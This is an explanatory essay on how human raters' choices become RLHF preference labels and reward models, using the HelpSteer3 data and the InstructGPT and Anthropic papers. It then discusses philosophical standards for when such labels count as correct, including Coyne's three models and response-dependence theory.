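# How AI preference labels depend on human raters, and whether they can be corrected

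## How do raters' choices become labels and rewards?

A preference label records which of two AI outputs is better for a given prompt. Developers of language models such as ChatGPT collect these labels in large numbers. The classic way is to show people, called raters, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Developers then use the labels to make the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

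The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the modern form of the method to a 2017 experiment with Atari games, which trained a system on people's preferences between stretches of play. Most later systems descend from the three-step recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. Developers turned to raters because nobody could write down a formula for a good answer. For many prompts, though, there may be no standard beyond people's reactions against which to check a label. It is then unclear whether correcting the label would remove a mistake or replace one group's taste with another's.

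### One prompt, two answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then train it on example questions with good answers (about 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe), so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. They begin using preference labels at this point, when the model can produce many different replies to the same prompt, some better than others.

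*The Nature of Preferences* gives an example from February 2025, when Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming couplets (poem A), and the other wrote looser verses that play on the fish's three-second memory (poem B). Lambert contrasts the pair with a question about who is president, which has a clear right answer.

A developer who wants a label for this pair will probably go through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how the buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, often long documents full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than the late ones. Teams also prefer labels on answers from the model they are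 training, or a closely related one, so old labels become less useful as models change.

The rater reads the instructions, sees the prompt with both poems, and picks a point on a scale. A common version has five points, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some of Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training, so a strong preference for poem A and a slight one produce the same label. The stored record consists of the prompt, the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" answer. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the one alternative shown, so both answers may be wrong. Lambert notes that a model can still learn from such a pair.

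Several raters often judge the same pair. Suppose ten people read the goldfish poems and seven choose A. The developer can store ten separate records or pool them into a single majority verdict for A, and this choice affects training.

### From labels to a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score in place of the next word. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Every item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge picks A over B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as exp(r), where r is the reward, gives

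P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A rater is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal rewards, and has a probability of about 0.88 of preferring a response whose reward is 2 higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it, and a reward of 3 can only be interpreted by comparing it with other rewards.

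Training adjusts the reward model to make the stored labels as probable as possible. For each label, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and large when the rejected one scores higher.

For the ten goldfish records, the average loss is −0.7 ln P − 0.3 ln(1 − P), where P is the model's probability that a rater prefers A. This is smallest at P = 0.7, which matches the vote and requires a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the developer had kept only the majority verdict, the loss would have no minimum. It would keep falling as the gap grew, and only outside factors would limit the gap. One is the common practice, which Lambert describes, of training on the data just once to avoid overfitting.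 Another is that a real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the labels on other pairs also affect this gap. For that reason, the gap would rarely be exactly 0.85 even with all ten records.

The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater. Ten people who would each pick A seven times out of ten therefore produce the same expected gap as seven people who always pick A and three who always pick B, even though only the second group has a lasting disagreement.

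### Tuning the language model

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for this step. The scores come from the reward model alone, so whatever it learned from the labels, good or bad, affects its scores for answers that no rater has judged.

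Reward models only approximate what people want, so a language model trained too hard to maximise the reward model's score produces high-scoring answers that read badly. Developers therefore penalise drift from the starting model by maximising the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting one.

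Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective. The ideal tuned model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the goldfish example, if the starting model was equally likely to write either poem, then at β = 1 the tuned model writes A seven times for every three times it writes B, which matches the raters' vote. At β = 0.1 the ratio is (7/3) to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, but a moderate split among raters can still lead the model to choose the same answer almost every time.

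Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It turns the exact solution around: if the ideal model follows from the rewards, the rewards follow from the ideal model. The reward of an answer equals β ln(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the new and old probabilities of that answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, that term cancels. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and gives a loss on the language model itself:

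loss = ln(1 + exp(β ln(π/π₀ for rejected) − β ln(π/π₀ for chosen)))

Training now raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against each answer's starting probability. This takes less computing power and a much simpler setup. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 both used it. The method uses the same labels, and its formula still has no term for the rater.

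### A dataset in detail: HelpSteer3-Preference

Companies rarely publish their human preference data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model that comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent human datasets available. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which contains 40,476 comparisons, each between answers from two of 17 models. The prompts come from collections of real conversations with chatbots.

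More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited raters for the English-language work, and Translated recruited them for the other languages. Entry requirements differed by type of task.

| Subset | Comparisons | Vendor | Extra requirement for raters | Largest shares of raters | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | none | US 57.3%, UK 16.9% | 0.896 |
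| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale AI | relevant degree | US 58.9%, UK 17.0% | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | software engineering experience | US 25.3%, India 19.9% | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | fluency in the language | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1% | 0.857 |

The guidelines told raters first to flag tasks that nobody should rate, such as requests for medical or legal advice, unsafe content, or anything that needed knowledge from after July 2024. Raters then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Finally, they stated a preference, choosing among "much better", "better" and "slightly better" in either direction, or "neither response is valid", and justified it in a sentence or two. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools.

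Three to five raters scored each pair. Wang and colleagues dropped every pair that any rater had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five raters score a pair −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1, so the stored label is −2, meaning "the first answer is better". Averaging all five would give −0.4, which rounds to a tie, and the Nvidia team left ties out of reward-model training. The two scores favouring the second answer therefore have no effect on the label, and the reward model is trained on a clear preference from a pair that plain averaging would have excluded.

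Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same answer to the same item. In the goldfish case, two raters drawn at random from the ten agree 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The version in the table also penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" lowers kappa far more than one over "slightly".

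The kappa for the whole dataset is 0.890, and anything above 0.8 conventionally counts as strong agreement. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control, and the removal of outlying verdicts and of pairs with much disagreement. Because the kappa is high partly due to those removals, it measures how consistent the remaining labels are and will overstate how far 6,400 people agreed about what makes a good answer.

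### Human labels beside other sources of reward

Developers now have alternatives to RLHF, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two of them. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check a model's answer automatically, for instance by comparing it with a known solution, and base the reward on the result. For open-ended tasks, they can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model score each answer against it. A third alternative is to have a language model, instead of a human rater, choose the better of two answers, sometimes with a written principle to guide it. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" was the earliest documented large-scale use of this kind of AI feedback.

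AI labels are appealing in large part because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than one cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have a lot of bias. He seems to understate human bias, since his own chapter on preference data warns that raters bring biases, including a preference for flattery and long answers.

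Developers still use human labels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, along with example answers and reinforcement learning data. Google (2026) gave the same list in a summary of Gemini's training data. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers right after the one on training data. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the world's strongest models available to do it.

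The exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, as Lambert says. Human comparisons are clearly still used, though nobody outside the companies can say what percentage of the data they make up. They probably play a bigger part for tone, style and open-ended requests than for mathematics, where automatic checks are cheaper and better.

### What a stored label depends on

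A stored label depends on the rater, the question, and the conditions under which the rater answers. For example, if three of the seven people who liked poem A are replaced by three who like B, the vote becomes 4 to 6. The fitted reward gap then goes from 0.85 to about −0.41, and the tuned model tends to favour B, though neither poem has changed.

Nvidia's code data illustrate how the question raters are asked can affect their labels. The instructions told raters to consider whether code had enough comments and followed a recognised style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on these labels picked the correct program in 54.8% of cases on JudgeBench, which tests only for correctness. One trained only on the science and mathematics labels scored 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions caused the lower score. Raters asked only which program works might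 well have labelled the same pairs differently.

Raters' choices can depend on the screen layout, the tools they may use, how many pairs they have already judged that day, and the habits their vendor instils. Lambert points out that the way options are displayed influences what people prefer, and that preferences can shift over a long series of comparisons, even though the training method treats each one as independent. In the Nvidia data, Scale AI's raters mostly gave one answer or the other a firm "better", while Translated's raters clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to judge more strongly, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less. Scale AI's raters also gave firm verdicts on the code prompts, which came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. This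 slightly favours the first explanation, though code is a different sort of task.

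## What would make a preference label correct?

Nobody can call a preference label wrong without knowing what it should match, even if it seems unreliable because it changes with the vendor or the wording of the instructions. Developers rarely say what their labels should match. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three possibilities. Raters may be extending the designers' judgement to new cases (extension), supplying evidence about something (evidence), or deciding a question that they have the authority to decide (authority).

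### One label under each standard

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the chorus of a rap song. Answer A quotes it in full, including a slur. Answer B blanks out the slur but adds a sneering remark about people who enjoy rap. A rater asked which answer is less offensive picks A.

Under extension, this label is wrong if the designers would have picked B. They have a view of what good answers look like but no time to judge thousands of pairs, so they hire raters to apply it for them. If the designers think any printed slur is worse than any sneer, the rater has made a mistake, even if she sincerely disagrees. The designers can overrule her whenever they like, and Coyne sees no reason for them not to.

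When labels serve as evidence, the rater gives the designers information they should take into account even if they would have answered differently. The information may be about a fact, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. The label is then wrong if it is false, and the designers need better evidence to overrule it. The information may also be about what a community believes or prefers. If 70% of the relevant community find B more offensive, then the label "A is less offensive" is correct, regardless of the designers' dislike of slurs.

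Coyne treats offensiveness as a question about community standards because he thinks there is no fact about it beyond those standards. Someone who thinks a slur wrongs the people it targets, whatever the public feels, would reply that the 70% are mistaken and the label is incorrect.

Suppose 30% of a community prefers response B and the rest prefer response A. Whether a rater who chooses B has made an error depends on how designers use her answer to learn about the community. If they rely on her to judge what most people there prefer, she is wrong. If they treat her as one member of a representative sample, an honest answer of B is correct because she belongs to the 30%. The sample can still mislead the designers if it contains too many people like her.

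On the authority view, a representative group of raters settles which label is correct. Its decision gives designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whereas evidence gives them a reason to believe something. A single rater lacks this authority. Coyne thinks a group could have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by its decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

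Suppose a panel of 100 people meets these conditions, hears from people the slur targets, and votes 55 to 45 that B is less offensive. The label "A" is now wrong because it doesn't match the panel's decision. Before the vote, there was no decision for it to match. The panel's verdict must still be a reasonable view of offensiveness, but the designers can't reject it merely because they disagree.

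Coyne argues that paid raters could make decisions that bind their employer, just as governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison shows that such an arrangement is possible, but a company would not have one if it replaced its panel after every unwelcome vote.

### Choosing, checking and pooling

Each standard calls for different raters and different checks. The table follows Coyne's recommendations.

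| Standard | Whom to choose | What to ask, for example | How to check raters | How to pool answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels, inter-rater agreement | One verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | Inter-rater agreement | Usually one verdict |
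| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the starting point |

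Gold labels are answers that designers treat as correct in advance. They suit labeling meant to extend the designers' own judgment, because the designers' view is then the standard. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, dropping raters who disagree with the gold labels removes part of the community from the sample. Low inter-rater agreement is a warning sign when raters are all looking for the same thing, but an accurate poll of a divided community will also show low agreement.

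When there is one right answer and raters err independently, a majority does better than any single rater. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. But if 70% of a community holds some view, a bigger panel just makes the majority verdict more certain to leave out the view of the other 30%. Keeping the ten goldfish votes from the earlier example as separate records preserves the split.

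In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) checked their raters in a way that fits extension, counting a rater as accurate when she preferred the same summary as the researchers. Pooling three raters' judgments raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters had disagreed with the researchers independently, and with the same probability on every pair, agreement would have risen to about 81%. The raters probably disagreed with the researchers in some of the same ways, and pooling can't remove differences that raters share.

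*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time on this task. Coyne recommends a single verdict under extension, where raters extend the designers' judgement, partly because designers' preferences are fairly uniform. But if two designers differ on more than a quarter of pairs, somebody has to decide whose judgement the raters are extending.

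Closer supervision can make raters agree more with researchers. In early work, Ziegler and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and a direct way to contact the research team. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 77% agreement between these raters and the researchers. Closer agreement counts as an improvement in the labels only if the researchers' judgement is the standard.

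Coyne recommends different standards for different questions. He would leave a chatbot's tone mostly to its designers, since they have a stake in how their product talks and there is no fact about the best tone. He would treat a medicine dose as a matter of evidence. He would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. There is a fact about who won, but he thinks the choice to refuse needs democratic input.

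Coyne therefore wants developers to collect a separate label for each quality they care about. This could help with data like the Nvidia code labels described earlier, where a rater who preferred well-commented code that didn't run could have given a label that was right about style but wrong about which program worked. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each quality. Coyne admits this, and says they must again choose between the designers, evidence and a representative group to settle the weights.

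### Coyne's reading of two papers from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates by how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a loose cut-off of 75% for each. They also graded candidates' own replies to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Coyne reads this as extension, and quotes a passage in which the researchers say they are aligning the model to their own preferences because they write the instructions and answer raters' questions about difficult cases.

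In the same discussion, Ouyang and colleagues say that the raters' own preferences and the prompts also influence whom the model follows. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who came mostly from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They also told raters to work out what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, which is a fact about somebody else that the researchers could get wrong too. Extension therefore describes how OpenAI selected its raters better than it describes what they had to judge.

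The screening doesn't seem to have selected raters who agree more with one another. The screened raters agreed 72.6% of the time, while an unscreened group from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. This is weak evidence about screening, because the researchers hired the second group for a different purpose, to see whether people who hadn't trained the model also liked its outputs.

The designers' standard also changed during the project. For the training labels, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they reversed this order because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. A label that followed the training instructions perfectly could therefore be wrong under the evaluation instructions.

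In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They assessed the 20 or so people who had produced about 80% of the data mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, rather than selecting raters by agreement. They expected people who wrote well to judge well too. They later found that the raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If the labels were meant to extend the researchers' own judgment, more than a third of them were wrong, but if they were meant as evidence of what people like the raters prefer, the disagreement is not in itself a defect.

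Coyne reads the Anthropic paper as treating raters' labels as evidence. The researchers chose raters for their judgement and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But a rater who decides what "helpful" means isn't reporting on an independent standard. She seems closer to exercising authority, yet this group had no claim to represent the public. None of the 28 selected raters in the paper's demographic table was older than 54.

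The project may not have needed a full standard of correctness. In a passage Coyne quotes, Bai and colleagues explain that they wanted to test their training methods, not to prescribe what the words mean. The test only required labels consistent enough for a model to learn from. But the researchers had told raters that lying isn't helpful, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Those labels look wrong by the researchers' own instruction, and raters could have found the problem by clicking the links.

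### Do mixed designs defeat themselves?

Coyne accuses both teams of a minor form of self-defeat, in which one part of a process works against another. For instance, a developer who wants to learn a community's standards would undermine that aim by removing raters for disagreeing with the designers. In his view, OpenAI wanted raters to follow its researchers but chose them partly because they knew what other groups find sensitive. Anthropic wanted independent judgement but, by his account, kept a Slack channel where staff and raters discussed hard cases.

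However, he allows an exception for designers who themselves want to follow some other standard. If they only want to match the community's view of offensiveness, raters who track that view are also doing what the designers want. This seems to cover OpenAI's question about cultural groups, because Ouyang and colleagues say they wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. The test on sensitive texts is harder to defend, because the researchers supplied the answers. A candidate who understood a group's sensitivities better than the researchers did could have lost marks for it.

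The charge against Anthropic is based on what staff sent through the Slack channel. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to keep pay fair and hear about problems, but they also used it to send selected raters advanced instructions, including a suggestion to treat factual inaccuracy as harmful. A rater who followed this suggestion was no longer relying only on her own idea of harm. That would spoil a survey of what raters find harmful, but it might well improve labels meant to identify actual harm.

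Coyne also accepts that authority and evidence can go together. He borrows an example from David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. People have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. The verdict still has force if the jury convicts the wrong person. If a panel of raters had the same kind of authority, its label could be mistaken and the designers could still have no right to change it.

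He calls the combination of authority and extension flatly inconsistent, which seems too strong. Designers who sincerely want a panel's decision to stand are carrying out their own wishes when they obey it. The conflict begins when they pick panel members who agree with them, or reverse votes they dislike. So a critic has to know what the designers were trying to achieve before she can show that their process defeats itself.

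When designers haven't decided which standard raters should apply, raters have to guess. Coyne cites OpenAI's instruction to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless, though this example is weaker than it looks because the researchers also defined "helpful" and illustrated it. But a rater who is asked only "which is less offensive?" can't tell whether to use the company's standards, her neighbours' or her own. If raters guess differently, the pooled labels won't match any of these standards. Coyne suspects that this partly explains low agreement among raters, but he has no experiment to show it.

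He is more worried about companies that misdescribe what they are doing. A company might announce that the public had decided what its chatbot may say, while quietly screening raters for agreement with its staff. The raters would then appear responsible for harmful answers, even though the designers had kept control.

These questions still arise when a language model is the judge, as it was for harmlessness but not for helpfulness in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). Coyne sees extension in the designers' choice of written principles, and evidence or authority in how the model applies them, since it draws on a vast amount of human writing. A label could be wrong because the model misapplied a principle, or it could follow the principle exactly and still be wrong by the community's standards.

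### A hidden true label or a spread of valid judgements

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, express part of this contrast mathematically. They study how to test classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, when raters disagree. For each item i, they define a response state s_i, the probability that a randomly chosen rater will apply each label. They treat every rating as an independent draw from s_i. If s_i is 0.8 for "offensive", each rating has an 80% chance of being "offensive", regardless of how other raters labeled the item.

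In their objective model, the item also has a true label g_i, which raters perceive with noise. Their subjective model has no g_i, only the distribution s_i, and every draw from it is a valid judgement. If 90% of raters say one post breaks a forum's rules and 60% say another does, the first post breaks the rules more in the subjective model. In the objective model, if both posts break the rules, they break them equally, and the violation in the first is easier to spot.

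The ratings look the same in either model. Seven votes out of ten for "A is less offensive" could come from raters who detect a fact imperfectly, or from a community that splits 70 to 30. More ratings would give a better estimate of s_i, but they couldn't show whether g_i exists.

The choice of model affects what developers should do with the ratings. Suppose 60% of raters would call each item offensive, and a classifier calls everything offensive. In the subjective model, the classifier should score 0.6, because it agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. But it scores about 0.65 against the majority vote of three raters and about 0.75 against the majority vote of eleven, and its score approaches 1 as the panel grows. Resnick and colleagues therefore advise scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results.

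Majority votes can mislead in the objective model too. Resnick and colleagues show that no fixed panel size always gives the score that the true labels would give. Suppose raters' labels are right for 90% of items. A classifier that is always right scores 90% against those labels, but so does one that is right for only 80% of items, if it repeats all the raters' mistakes and makes its own on another 10%. A reward model could likewise do well on a test against fresh labels by learning the raters' errors.

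The objective model fits both evidence about a fact and extension, since g_i can be either a fact about the world or what a company's policy implies. The subjective model fits evidence about a community. Neither model fits authority very well, because a vote creates a label instead of estimating an existing one.

Tracking disagreement can also be useful in practice when a true label exists. A hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have caught. Resnick and colleagues recommend the subjective scoring method in such cases too.

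The subjective model doesn't fully fit real rating work, because it treats every label as valid, even one entered by a slip of the mouse. Elsewhere in the same paper, Resnick and colleagues describe label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater gives and her true judgement. A rater can make that kind of mistake about the rap lyrics even if there is no fact about which answer is less offensive.

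### Does "constructed" mean "cannot be mistaken"?

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) make the broader argument that people construct every ground truth, meaning the data that developers treat as correct when they train or test a system. Somebody decides what to observe, which features to record, which labels to allow and who will assign them, and different decisions would have produced a different ground truth. They apply this argument to instrument readings as well as to opinions.

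The paper's examples suggest that labels can be mistaken as well as different from one another. One team catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars and counted a crater as fresh only if they had pictures of the spot from before and after the impact. Högberg and colleagues think it likely that some fresh craters were labeled "not fresh" because of gaps in the pictures. Such a label would fit the catalogue's definition but be wrong about the crater. In a well-known mushroom dataset, the compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, a sensible precaution that would mislabel any edible ones.

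Högberg and colleagues accept that inattention and lack of expertise cause labeling errors, but add that some differences between raters are not mistakes. They mainly argue that a ground truth is reliable only in a particular context, so developers should record the choices behind it and try alternatives. They are right that developers can't avoid such choices, but choosing a question doesn't determine its answer. If a developer chooses to ask what most adults in India find offensive, a rater can still get the answer wrong.

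Another Mars example shows how easily a change of standard can pass for an improvement. Researchers trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then merged the types into five broader classes, and a new model reached 92%, a gain that didn't require finding any wrong labels. In preference data, too, a correction removes an error by some stated standard, while a substitution adopts another standard, or another group of raters, without showing that the old label was wrong. If a rater applying the chatbot designers' policy on slurs clicked A for the rap lyrics by accident, changing her label to B is a correction. If the designers replace that policy with a poll of the community, the right label changes from B to A, which is a substitution.

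A constructed label can be wrong if something other than the rater's answer determines whether it is correct, such as the age of a crater, the wording of a policy or the result of a poll. When a label is grounded in responses, meaning that raters' responses determine whether it is correct, it is harder to explain how it could be wrong, because the rater's own answer helps make it correct.

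## If raters' responses set the standard, can the raters be wrong?

People's responses can set a standard that people sometimes fail to meet, and colour is the usual example. Whether a tomato is red seems to depend partly on how it looks to people. But someone who calls the tomato brown under a yellow street lamp is mistaken, even if a whole crowd under the same lamp agrees.

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts like red. As Pettit (2005) explains in *Response-Dependence Theories*, anyone who understands such a concept can accept a rule like this without doing experiments: something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. The general form is

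X is F if and only if suitable people would respond to X in way R in favourable conditions.

Philosophers have applied this form to much more than colour. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) discusses accounts of moral wrongness as a disposition to produce disapproval in certain beings under certain conditions. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) defines a value roughly as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

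A developer who wants people's responses to settle which of two answers is more helpful faces the same questions. One possible definition is

Answer A is more helpful than answer B if and only if people who ask this kind of question would choose A for their own use after reading both and checking anything that mattered to them.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is brief and works. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but recommends bleach, which damages wool. A rater who has only thirty seconds picks B. Her label is wrong under this definition because she would have chosen A if she had looked up what bleach does to wool. A rater's choice can therefore be mistaken even though the definition relies only on people's choices.

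### Detecting a fact or determining it

A rule of this form can be true even when responses don't make anything right or wrong. Pharmacologists with good references and plenty of time would nearly always pick the right dose of a medicine. But the dose is right because of what the drug does in the body, and the pharmacologists merely detect that it is right. The philosopher Crispin Wright has stressed that for a property to be response-dependent, things must also, in some sense, have it because of how people respond to them.

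*The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) presents Wright's contrast as a question about why people's best judgements match the truth. People in ideal conditions may be very good at tracking an independent fact, or their judgements may make it a fact. Reliability alone doesn't decide between these explanations. People have special authority about whether they are in pain, but Boghossian says nobody is tempted to conclude that their judgements create the pain.

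He thinks it clearly makes sense to say that judgements determine what is chic or fashionable, but less clearly what colour something is. With preference labels, raters' responses may well determine which goldfish poem is more charming, but raters can only detect which of two programs runs. The wool jumper question involves both. Raters' responses don't affect what bleach does to wool, but whether a friendly tone makes up for a few extra lines may depend entirely on what people would choose.

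Philosophers also disagree about what a response-dependent word names. Johnston explored the theory that "red" names the disposition to look red. Pettit points out that people want to say a tomato looks red because it is red, which is hard to defend as a causal explanation if being red is just being disposed to look red. The alternative theory is that "red" can name a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light, and that people's responses explain why the word became attached to that property instead of another.

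Applied to labels, the first theory would mean that a "more helpful" answer is one that raters tend to choose in good conditions. On the second theory, "more helpful" could refer to a feature of the answer itself, such as whether it leaves the user able to clean the jumper. Raters' responses would have established this feature as the meaning of "helpful", but raters could still overlook it in a particular answer. The second theory also makes it easier to say that raters chose an answer because it was more helpful.

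### When are conditions favourable?

The rule is empty if "favourable" means "whatever makes the answer right". Boghossian illustrates this with conditions that make a person infallible about colour. By definition, people would judge colours correctly in those conditions. They would also count the stars correctly in conditions that made them infallible about stars, but this doesn't make the number of stars depend on anybody's judgement.

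Wright therefore requires a substantial description of the conditions. We must also be able to establish whether they hold without relying on facts about which things are, say, blue. Otherwise those facts would already be fixed before anyone's judgement could determine them.

A developer could meet both requirements by stipulating that raters have read both answers, can use a search engine and have judged fewer than fifty pairs that day. Someone could check all this without knowing which answer is more helpful. Stipulating that raters are not taken in by unhelpful answers would not meet the requirements. Stipulating that raters are experts would meet them if "expert" means someone with a relevant degree, which Nvidia's science and mathematics raters needed, but not if it just means someone who tends to pick the more helpful answer.

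Even a careful list of conditions can leave something out, because what people conclude from what they see depends on their other beliefs. In Boghossian's example, Neil mistakes a currawong for a magpie. He may have a false belief about what magpies look like, or he may trust the Pope on everything and believe the Pope has called this bird a magpie. The number of background beliefs that could cause this mistake has no obvious limit.

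Boghossian directs this argument at philosophers who want to explain meaning, and who therefore can't mention beliefs or meanings when they describe the ideal conditions. Developers don't face this restriction, so they can require that raters know what bleach does to wool. But they can't list every relevant false belief in advance, so in practice they will add conditions after seeing verdicts that look wrong.

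A developer can reasonably discount responses given in poor conditions if she can identify the problem without relying on her disagreement with the raters, for example that the screen cut off the last paragraph. It becomes suspicious if she finds a new defect whenever raters disagree with her. Her opinion then sets the standard, because she counts conditions as favourable only when the raters share it.

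### Mistakes by one rater and by everyone

A single rater can be wrong, for example by clicking the wrong button or misreading an answer that the others read correctly. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, compares this to a dispute about colour. If one person disagrees with nearly everybody else about the exact colour of an object, he is more likely to be colour-blind than to be the only one who sees it correctly. The majority's view is evidence of the colour, but it might be wrong. Pettit contrasts this with questions of more or less arbitrary convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a "box", where the majority can't be wrong.

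A rater is less clearly wrong when she has read everything carefully and is still outnumbered, like the three readers who preferred goldfish poem B. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) discusses such cases as a recurring problem for theories that define value by people's responses. These theories refer to how "we" would respond, but we may not all respond the same way.

A whole group of raters can also be wrong if they all judge under poor conditions. Suppose the rating screen shows only the first hundred words of each answer, and B's advice to use bleach comes later. All ten raters pick B. Inter-rater agreement is perfect, but all ten labels are wrong by the raters' own standard, because each rater would have picked A after reading to the end.

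Poor conditions could last much longer than one batch of labels. Pettit allows that a whole generation could miss a property because of some obstacle that people only discover later. He mentions a suggestion from 2021 that people have evolved greater sensitivity to violet, which would explain why the colour began to appear in paintings only from the 1860s. This explanation seems doubtful, since chemists introduced new violet dyes and pigments at about that time, but it shows how everyone alive could give the same wrong answer when nobody could yet notice the error.

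If raters' responses determine the property, though, the raters can't all be wrong in favourable conditions. A critic who thinks they are all wrong has to find something unfavourable about the conditions or deny that responses determine the property.

### Whose responses count?

The rule must also specify who counts as suitable. Suppose a developer's present raters would, in favourable conditions, prefer short answers to factual questions, and the developer replaces them with people who would prefer long ones. Whether the new labels are mistaken depends on what "suitable people" means in the standard.

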